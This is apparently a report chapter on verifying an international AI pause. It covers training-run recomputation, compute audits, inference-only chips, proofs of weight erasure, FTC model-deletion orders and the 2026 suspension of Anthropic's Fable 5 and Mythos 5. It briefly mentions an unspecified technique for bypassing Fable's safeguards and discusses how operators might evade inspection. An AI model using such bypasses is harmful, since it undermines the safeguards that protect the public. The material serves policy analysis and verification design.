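Suppose the company from the earlier example declares a 30-day training run on 8,000 of its 9,800 H100s. It records the code, the data and the order of that data during training. Every half hour it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. The checkpoints divide the run into 1,440 segments.

The company keeps these files and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each one, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online technical proposal, relies on such fingerprints. They keep the company from secretly rewriting its records after it learns which ones the inspector wants to see. Network taps provide separate evidence of what the chips sent one another, and the company cannot predict which link the inspector will sample, or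 when.

After the run, the inspector picks 30 segments at random. For each one, the company loads the opening checkpoint, the code and the data into a separate cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster repeats the half hour of training. If the result matches the closing checkpoint, the segment is probably genuine. Rounding can differ slightly between machines, so the two sides have to agree in advance how much mismatch to accept.

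If a tenth of the segments were false, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 2 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. Each segment took 4,000 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 400 similar chips would need about 12 days to repeat all 30. The repeated work would be roughly 2 per cent of the original.

The inspector would provide and guard the trusted cluster so that the company could not rig it. The company would control what information left the room, perhaps allowing only a pass or a fail, so that the inspector could not steal the model. Choosing chips for this cluster is difficult. An American inspector might not trust the results from a Chinese chip, and emulating an AI chip in software instead could cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real one, according to one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.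 Alternatively, the company could convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, and the inspector could compare the results.

A match is good evidence but not proof, because an operator might fake records of work that never took place. Baker and colleagues list better ways to detect such fakes among the open research problems. Once the inspector accepts that the model came from the declared run, it can check whether the model obeys the rules, for example by testing it for dangerous abilities, though the quality of the available tests limits how reliable this check can be.

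Recomputation does not show what else the chips were doing that month. In 30 days, 9,800 chips provide about 7.06 million chip-hours. The training run accounts for 5.76 million. Suppose the company attributes another million to serving customers and 200,000 to idle time and repairs. That leaves 96,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 per cent of the total, unexplained.

The inspector would compare the whole account with the power readings, since a working chip draws far more electricity than an idle one. If chips listed as idle drew full power, or if the training run took longer than it should have, the company might be running another job. To judge whether a run took too long, the inspector needs a good estimate of how fast an honest operator could have done the declared work, and researchers do not yet have a complete method for producing one. More meters would also help, but putting one on every chip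 would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

At 40 per cent of full speed, the missing 96,000 chip-hours could perform about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 14 times the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, but only a seventh of the level it bans. Baker and colleagues think off-chip checks suit agreements that can tolerate large errors, probably in their early years, before better algorithms and a growing supply of chips make small gaps dangerous. If a result is unclear, they would have the inspector ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown.

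### What trusted execution environments add

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running while hiding the data. The industry calls this technique Confidential Computing, and Nvidia has built a version into its recent AI chips. A chip with this feature could produce evidence about a job while running it, so the inspector would have less to reconstruct afterwards.

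When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot checks that its system software is an approved version. The company then supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspector supplies an encrypted test. Both have already read the program that will run the test on the model. The chip runs this program in its protected area, signs the result with a secret key stored in the hardware, and releases it. The inspector learns whether the model passed without seeing the weights, and the company cannot prepare the model for the questions because it never sees them.

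The chip could sign a similar record for every training or inference job. If its system software required these records, the company could not secretly omit one. Inspectors could then test every claim except the one about undeclared data centres, and do so more accurately than with power meters. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the US developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

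All this requires the inspector to trust that the chip's designer left no hidden way in, that the factory built the design it was given, that nobody has extracted the secret key, and that the system software has no serious flaws. A business that rents a cloud server makes similar assumptions, but it does not usually expect its supplier to attack the chip. An inspector might suspect a government that has had the chips in its own buildings for years. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on Nvidia, and American inspectors on Huawei, unless the two countries could examine each other's designs and factories in great detail.

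Intel reported that in 2024 alone researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own version of Confidential Computing and that of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has many more AI chips than that. Confidential Computing is already usable on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but Baker and colleagues suggest that inspections between rival states might have to start with simpler methods and add it later.

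### Prototypes and cruder checks

Engineers have begun trying to build some of this. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss recomputation, Confidential Computing and analog sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the organisers. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. One company, Amodo Design, released work in June on algorithms for checking training and inference. According to its essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support such tools.

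To judge a prototype, governments would need to know how often it misses a hidden job and how often it wrongly flags an honest operator, based on tests in which skilled people tried hard to fool it. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who supports a pause in training, said in October that the tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become "really solid". In the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one participant recommended using checks on inference and audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready.

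Simpler measures might be enough in the meantime. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a rack that serves customers mainly sends out text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* therefore considers replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second. Alternatively, devices on the cables could verify that traffic stayed below 100 kilobytes a second.

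Even the lower limit looks compatible with serving text. Google had roughly 3 million H100 equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That is about 6,200 tokens, or 25 kilobytes, a second for a rack of 100 H100 equivalents. The limit would hinder services that handle video and models too large for one rack. It would not stop a permitted model from helping with forbidden research, because research ideas can be sent in very little data. It would also protect less if developers learned to train with much less communication between chips.

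If rivals trusted none of these methods, they could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from the other side would confirm that the hardware had no power. Its alternative is to let inspectors see every job in full. An inspector can easily tell whether a chip has power, but switching the chips off would end all the owner's income from serving customers. Better verification technology is valuable largely because it would let holders give up less.

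### Audited reports from companies

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report what share of their computing they spend on various activities, and that an outside auditor check each report. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs something like this unless it shuts the chips off completely, because a company could evade almost any other rule by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitored. Even a rule that delayed a company's internal use of its newest model would require auditors to know what all its chips were running. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

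The details are in Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip. For each job it would record the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, it would also record the model, the code and data, or the text that went in and out, unless the company had agreed with a customer not to keep the text. The company would convert different chips into a common unit and use both AI and people to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

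| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves AI capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. Adding the customer work that feeds back into training brings the total for capabilities to 66 per cent. In a second example, where the company has agreed to slow down, that total falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. Slowing down is a much milder demand than most forms of surrender, because the company would keep its chips and could earn more from them.

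Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. Outsiders could then see whether those projects looked like what the company claimed.

They do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to evade it. They claim that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This is their estimate for a system they are proposing, and only audits of real companies could confirm it.

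If the error is 6 per cent of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might be using 26 per cent. That would still be a large cut from 66 per cent. But a check with that much error would be useless for enforcing MIRI's ban, because 6 per cent of a million H100 equivalents is 60,000, enough to complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 hours.

The method's main weaknesses are that a company may use computers that belong to someone else or describe capabilities research as safety work, that executives may lie, and that staff may hide things from executives. Dean and Larsen would therefore include the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and later in financial disclosures or regulations with serious penalties. They expect chief executives who might be liable for a false report to investigate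 their own companies more thoroughly. Penalties would probably be better at deterring outright lies than at deterring generous interpretation, because a doubtful classification is easier to defend than an invented number.

Audits of this kind could show an American regulator that American companies were slowing down. They would reassure Beijing less, because a government that wanted to cheat could pressure both the company and its auditor. The reports could still help with an international agreement by giving companies practice keeping the records that foreign inspectors would later need.

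### Chips that cannot practically train a new model

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to reduce how much inspectors must watch. Factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause in training might last about ten years. They assume that the United States and China both want a pause, but only if each can verify the other's.

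Inference-only chips are feasible because training a model requires operations that running it does not. To generate text, a chip passes data forward through the model, one token at a time. To train the model, it must also work backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, and then change the weights. The chips would restrict the operations that only training needs. Their makers could also set them to run only models that had passed safety standards.

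Companies have commercial reasons to make specialised inference chips anyway. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that a chip has to read all of a model's weights from memory to produce a single token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) found that the arithmetic units of a standard AI chip work at less than a tenth of their capacity during this step. A chip with more memory and less arithmetic capacity could therefore run models well but train them badly. Such chips alone would not be enough to enforce a ban, since a cheat could make up for their slowness by using more of them.

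The most restrictive version builds one model's weights permanently into the circuits. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites an existing example, Taalas's HC1, which contains a small Llama model and produces up to 17,000 tokens a second. AMD bought Taalas in August. Few customers want chips like this while better models appear every few months, but they would be more attractive if nobody were training new ones. If someone later finds a flaw in the model, it might be hard to correct without replacing the chip.

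With inference-only chips, inspectors would no longer have to check every declared job for hidden training. They could concentrate on the factories and on older chips, which owners would have to phase out as replacements arrived. Like MIRI, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that production can be controlled, and it adds that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. But inspectors would also need to confirm that a chip's circuits matched the approved design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A government that hid the ability to train inside an apparently harmless chip could openly build up a large stock.

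Inference-only chips could also contribute to training indirectly. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt large numbers of tasks, which is inference, and then training them on the successful attempts. A cheating party could use its legal chips to make the attempts and a fairly small hidden stock of older chips to do the training, so inspectors would still have some reason to monitor what the legal chips produced.

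The supporters' best argument is that to train a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra, a cheat would need to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while persuading everyone that the chips were serving customers. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and also claims that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Stopping the production of training chips would also address a problem with Plan A, which pauses AI development from 2035 to 2040 but lets the number of chips keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the more chips a country has, the sooner it could secretly reach the paused frontier and pass it. In the paper's model, halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation sustainable for 31.8 months, a little over half of Plan A's pause, while doubling it would make cooperation impossible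 from the start. Under the October proposal, the stock of chips that could train a rival model would shrink as the pause went on.

Chip owners would give up more than under simple inspection because they would eventually lose their current chips, although the replacements could do most of the work that customers pay for. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the proposal's authors accept that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips. They also warn that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies unless governments regulated them.

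Their estimate of a decade or more depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after four years and two after ten. Unless the pause also greatly slowed that progress, inspectors would be looking for a few ordinary-looking machines long before the decade ended.

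## Deleting, withdrawing and handing over model weights

Model weights are harder to surrender convincingly than chips because the holder can give up one copy and keep another. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and a network link that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes.

Running a large service normally requires thousands of copies of the model's weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two standard eight-chip servers. A company serving customers on 100,000 H100s would have about 6,000 copies in use at once, besides its backups. It would probably also have checkpoints from the last days of training, which could be nearly as good as the finished model. Even a company that wanted to delete everything might overlook some of these, and it could not delete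 stolen copies.

Deleting 99 per cent of the copies of a model also achieves much less than surrendering 99 per cent of a company's chips, because any remaining copy contains the whole model. A company that hides 1 per cent of its chips keeps only 1 per cent of its computing power.

### What a holder can prove

A holder can show that a particular device no longer contains the weights by destroying it in front of an inspector or using one of the erasure protocols described below. The holder can also show that a public service has stopped, because anyone can try to use it. If the holder hands over a copy of the weights, the inspector can compute the copy's digital fingerprint and compare it with the one the developer registered after training. A match shows that the holder has not substituted a weaker model.

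Fingerprints are much less useful for finding hidden copies. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint but barely affects how the model works, so someone hiding a copy could easily disguise it.

None of this evidence rules out another copy. An inspector can check a list of chips against the manufacturers' sales records, but no supplier records how often a company has copied its own files. To find another copy, the inspector would have to search every disk the holder might have used, in any country, or hope that an employee reported it.

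Developers could make deletion easier to verify by ensuring that the weights only ever leave a group of secure chips in encrypted form. Destroying the keys would then make every copy useless at once. The inspector would need to be confident that no unencrypted copy had left the chips since training began, and that the chips could protect the keys even from an owner with physical access to the hardware. Current AI chips are probably not secure enough for rival states to rely on this method.

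Controlling chips may partly substitute for controlling weights, because a model cannot run without hardware. Someone with a hidden copy but no large data centre could not serve millions of customers or run thousands of automated researchers. But two servers with eight H100s each could run the trillion-weight model in this example, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave that number of chips unmonitored. At the average rate for Google's chips in late 2025, these 16 chips would produce about 1,000 tokens a second. That is very little for a large company but could be plenty for a small group looking for flaws in other people's software.

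### Proofs of secure erasure

Computer scientists have worked out how a device can prove that it has erased its own memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof of secure erasure as an exchange between two parties. The verifier, here the inspector's computer, checks for evidence that the prover, the device meant to erase itself, erased its memory during the exchange.

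The basic method is to fill the device's memory with new data. Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software version in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). The verifier sends a new random value as large as the device's whole memory, which the device stores and then returns. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room for its old contents. The verifier has to finish sending before it accepts anything back, or the device could return each piece as it arrived without storing it.

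*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) states the condition formally. In every successful run, the device's memory must at some step equal the value held by the verifier, and that value must be as large as the device's entire writable memory.

Sending this much data over a 10-gigabit link would take about 13 minutes each way for a terabyte of memory and about 22 hours each way for a 100-terabyte storage system. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs reduced the traffic by having the verifier send only a short random value. The device uses this value to calculate a table of numbers large enough to fill its memory, and the verifier then asks for several entries, which the device must return quickly. A device that had kept some of its old contents would be missing part of the table, and recalculating the missing entries should take too long.

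These protocols fail if the device can get help, because a neighbouring computer could store the random data and supply the answers while the device kept the weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* notes that all the software-based protocols up to 2019 assumed that the verifier and the device were isolated from everyone else. Bursuc and colleagues developed three protocols that they prove secure even when the device has an outside accomplice, provided that communication with the accomplice is relatively slow.

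The network connection in an AI data centre would be extremely fast, so inspectors would probably have to unplug each server from it before testing. They would also need to know how much memory each server had. If a server had 1.5 terabytes and its owner declared only one, the owner could fill the declared part with random data and keep a copy of the model in the rest, compressed to half a byte per weight with some loss of quality.

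Researchers designed this kind of protocol mainly for small devices, such as sensors, so erasing a hall of AI servers would be a new use for it. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not reveal whether the owner had copied the weights beforehand. Its main advantage over shredding is that the owner keeps the hardware, so it suits an agreement that bans a particular model but allows the chips to do other work.

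### Court and agency orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The models in these cases were far smaller than today's leading AI models.

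Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had broken its promise to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which the FTC made final without changes in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent, and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information.

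For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. If another legal duty required it to keep some material, it had to explain what it was keeping and why, then delete it within 30 days of that duty ending. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records within 10 days, interview any staff who agreed, and send investigators posing as customers.

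After a privacy group asked to see the results, the FTC (2021) promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report. By the time the report appeared, the company had renamed itself Paravision and was selling face recognition to businesses and governments. Its chief executive swore to the report in May 2022. Paravision wrote only one sentence about deletion, confirming that it had submitted the required statements on time. Elsewhere, it said it had not used any of the app's data to train the technology it was selling. It did not mention an outside check, and the order had not required one. The FTC may have used its investigative powers without publicising it.

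The second order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children run by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. According to the FTC, a federal court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. WW and Kurbo had to destroy models or algorithms built with data they had collected from children without parental consent. The companies again certified their own compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that they had to give the FTC a written statement describing how they had notified parents, giving the number of accounts that had received notice, and confirming that they had destroyed the information from accounts without consent.

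The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops, 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every third party, apart from government bodies, that had received the material, instruct each one to delete it, and demand written confirmation. It had to send the FTC a copy of these instructions.

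That clause comes closest to testing completeness, because it could produce written evidence from people other than the holder. But Rite Aid drew up the list of recipients, so the FTC would not hear from anyone the company left out.

| Order | Deadline for deleting models | Who certified the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | 90 days | The company, under penalty of perjury |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | 45 days | The company, under penalty of perjury, with written confirmation demanded from recipients |

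The threat of a perjury charge probably helps deter lying inside one country, because the person who signs takes a personal risk and former employees may know the truth. These companies also had fairly little to gain from cheating. Everalbum had already closed its app, and a face recognition company can train a replacement on other data. A government ordered by its rivals to delete its best model would have much more to lose, and no foreign court could easily prosecute its officials for lying.

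### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter restricting both models. The letter, whose text Bloomberg (2026) obtained, required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia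 or other countries of concern might use the models.

The company first responded by complying with the order and objecting to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without details of the concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers.

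Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had recently filed confidentially to go public and that investors had valued it at $965 billion, so openly defying the government would have been extremely costly.

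Anthropic had said that it was recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, any of whom could easily check whether it still answered. Outsiders could not as easily check whether Anthropic's foreign employees had stopped using the models internally. Access had also been open for three days, long enough for users to save answers that might help train another model, a technique called distillation. Switching off the service cannot retrieve saved answers.

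Anthropic did not surrender the weights. The order restricted who could receive or use the models, but did not require the company to delete the weights or give the government a copy. Anthropic kept them throughout and restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. The shutdown of the service was therefore not proof that the model had been deleted.

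The difference between access and weights also matters in law. US export rules cover the release of technology, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, doubts that answering a customer's questions counts, since the customer never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had taken the opposite view to the letter's in three published opinions on remote access to software, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Sending the weights abroad would fit the usual meaning of an export much better. The letter therefore relied on its weaker legal argument to control access, which was easier to observe than a transfer of weights.

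On 18 June four members of Congress asked for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued five days later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

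The dispute ended in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. He noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

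By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it said, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It wrote that government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, and maintained that the technique had never exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company for these technical claims, although they could see that the models had been withdrawn and then restored.

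The case is good evidence that a government can make a domestic company stop a public service within hours, even when the company disagrees. It is weak evidence about surrendering weights, because Anthropic could comply fully and still expect to get its business back. A demand for permanent deletion would have given the company a much stronger reason to resist in court, and it would have given an employee a reason to keep a copy.

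### Access before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, this access is voluntary, can be given up to 30 days before release, and is meant to make the models more secure. A participating company lets officials test a model but keeps control of the weights, so it surrenders even less than Anthropic did in June.

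Officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. As of September, according to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or disclose who had taken part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chose to say publicly that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive.

They could not tell from his statement which tests officials ran, what the results were or whether OpenAI changed anything because of them. Nor could they tell whether customers later received the version that officials had tested. A developer could publish the fingerprint of the tested weights and let an auditor compare it with the weights on its servers. This would help show whether customers were getting the tested version, but not whether the test was any good.

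The government's testing centre could in principle provide some of the missing information, but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics worried that the tech industry's interests could influence its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

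Since June, it has also become less clear how voluntary the access is. Anthropic was negotiating with the department that had imposed controls on its models while those controls were still in force. When the controls ended, it promised the government expanded early access, staff to help the testers, and computing power for their research. It might have offered much of this anyway since, as it pointed out, it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

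OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a similar case. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released the model first to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called the limited release a short-term step. No published order required it, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. If companies believe that refusing could lead to export controls, their participation is evidence of how they respond to pressure as well as of what they would choose freely.

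### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes its weights, it cannot take them back, even if it cooperates fully. It can remove the file from its own website, but people who have downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on. Download records might identify some of the first recipients, but not those who got the model from a friend or another website, so an inspector would have no complete list of holders.

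Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model and a recall persuades 99.9 per cent of them to delete it. Fifty people would still have copies, and any of them could publish the model again the next day, so a compliance rate that would be remarkable for a recall of almost anything else would not be enough. Paying people to surrender their copies would not help either, since a holder could sell one copy and keep another, or make more to sell.

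After the June order, Anthropic tested Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the disputed report and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Moonshot is known for publishing the weights of its Kimi models. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off in an evening, but it could not switch off copies of a published model on other people's computers.

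The law offers little help. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which reflects constitutional protection for free access to information. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quoted, said that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s limits on strong encryption, had generally failed.

An agreement could still ban further publication, and it could limit how much anyone retrains the models already in circulation, as MIRI's draft does. Both measures would slow the spread of more capable models. Governments could also restrict the chips needed to run the largest published models, but many smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

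## What arms-control theory predicts about cheating

Inspectors can deter cheating even though they may never find every hidden chip or copied file. A holder considering cheating has to weigh what it would gain if undetected against what it would lose if caught. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The simplest version shows how often inspectors need to catch cheats to deter cheating, and many disputes in arms-control theory are about whether its assumptions hold.

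### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a holder would gain g by cheating undetected and lose L if caught, both compared with what it would get by complying. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > g / (g + L)

If the gain from cheating (g) is 1 and the penalty for being caught (L) is 4, inspectors need to catch more than 20 per cent of violations to deter cheating. If L falls to 1, they need to catch more than half. Inspectors who miss most violations can therefore still deter cheating, provided the penalty is large compared with the gain.

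Inspectors also do not have to visit every site. Suppose a country has declared 100 data centres, 5 of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that all 5 are among the 80 they do not visit is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32 per cent. The chance of visiting at least one is about 68 per cent, well above the 20 per cent in the example. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would have to visit 45 sites.

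The country could respond by moving all its forbidden work to one site, which would reduce the chance of a visit to 20 per cent. But that site would have to be much larger, and inspectors might notice it in other ways. Inspectors could also choose a new random 20 sites every year, which would give them a 49 per cent chance of reaching the site within three years.

These calculations assume that the offending sites are on the list, that the country cannot predict which sites inspectors will choose, and that inspectors recognise every violation at the sites they visit. If inspectors missed half of those violations, the 68 per cent would fall to 41 per cent. The calculations also assume that the country has a reasonable idea of p and cares about its average result. A government in which one ministry would benefit from cheating and another would suffer the penalty might not behave this way.

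False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less safe. If inspectors wrongly punished one honest holder in ten, they would have to catch more than 28 per cent of cheats, instead of 20, to deter cheating. Honest holders of chips could easily be accused, since some chips fail or go missing without anyone hiding them.

### What happens after detection

A treaty can specify a penalty, but L depends on what other governments do when they catch a violator. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?" American officials were then preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests. Iklé thought that a government would cheat despite a high risk of detection if it expected to discourage, avoid or withstand the response.

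In the example, if a cheat keeps its gain when nobody responds, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response has to exceed 20 per cent to deter cheating. If the holder thinks the chance that anyone will respond is one in four, inspectors have to catch more than 80 per cent of cheats. If the chance of a response is below one in five, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

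*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how world opinion might react to cheating and how the injured country might respond politically and militarily. Its military options were to restore the position that would have existed without an agreement, or to go further and leave the cheat worse off. Restoration is a weak deterrent because a cheat gains if it is not caught and merely returns to an arms race if it is. It would deter a government that valued the agreement highly, but not one that had signed reluctantly.

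Iklé was pessimistic about the other responses too. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he thought that people around the world would soon forget a violation and that sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured country might also not want to put its other plans at risk. To deter violations effectively, it would have to accept higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

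Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had much better means of handling violations, including specialised inspectorates and a larger role for the UN Security Council, but did not always want to use them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian members in Iraq's. Many governments also doubted American evidence, though he suspected some found it more convenient to dispute it than to impose penalties.

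The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If officials were as reluctant to act on violations involving AI chips, they would make L small even though the treaty's text stayed the same.

The response must also come in time. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, defined effective verification as detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopts this test for AI and adds that monitoring that fails it can still help by leaving potential cheats unsure whether they will be detected. With model weights, the response must come before the developer finishes training and makes a copy. After that, other governments could still punish the developer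 or restart their own programmes, but they could not take the model away.

### Models of an AI pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has applied this reasoning to an AI pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries stop developing more capable models when one is six months behind the other. Each can comply or secretly continue. Gan assigns these payoffs to each country:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
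|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Compared with a mutual pause, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, because the rival then restarts its own programme and both countries race. Cheating is therefore worse than complying, on average, when the chance of being caught is above 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the country that was cheated, while waiting is worth only 0.6.

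At this threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That may satisfy an economist studying incentives, but it would alarm a government that thought its rival might act irrationally. In Gan's model, reducing the chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring they would pay for would catch a cheating follower about half the time.

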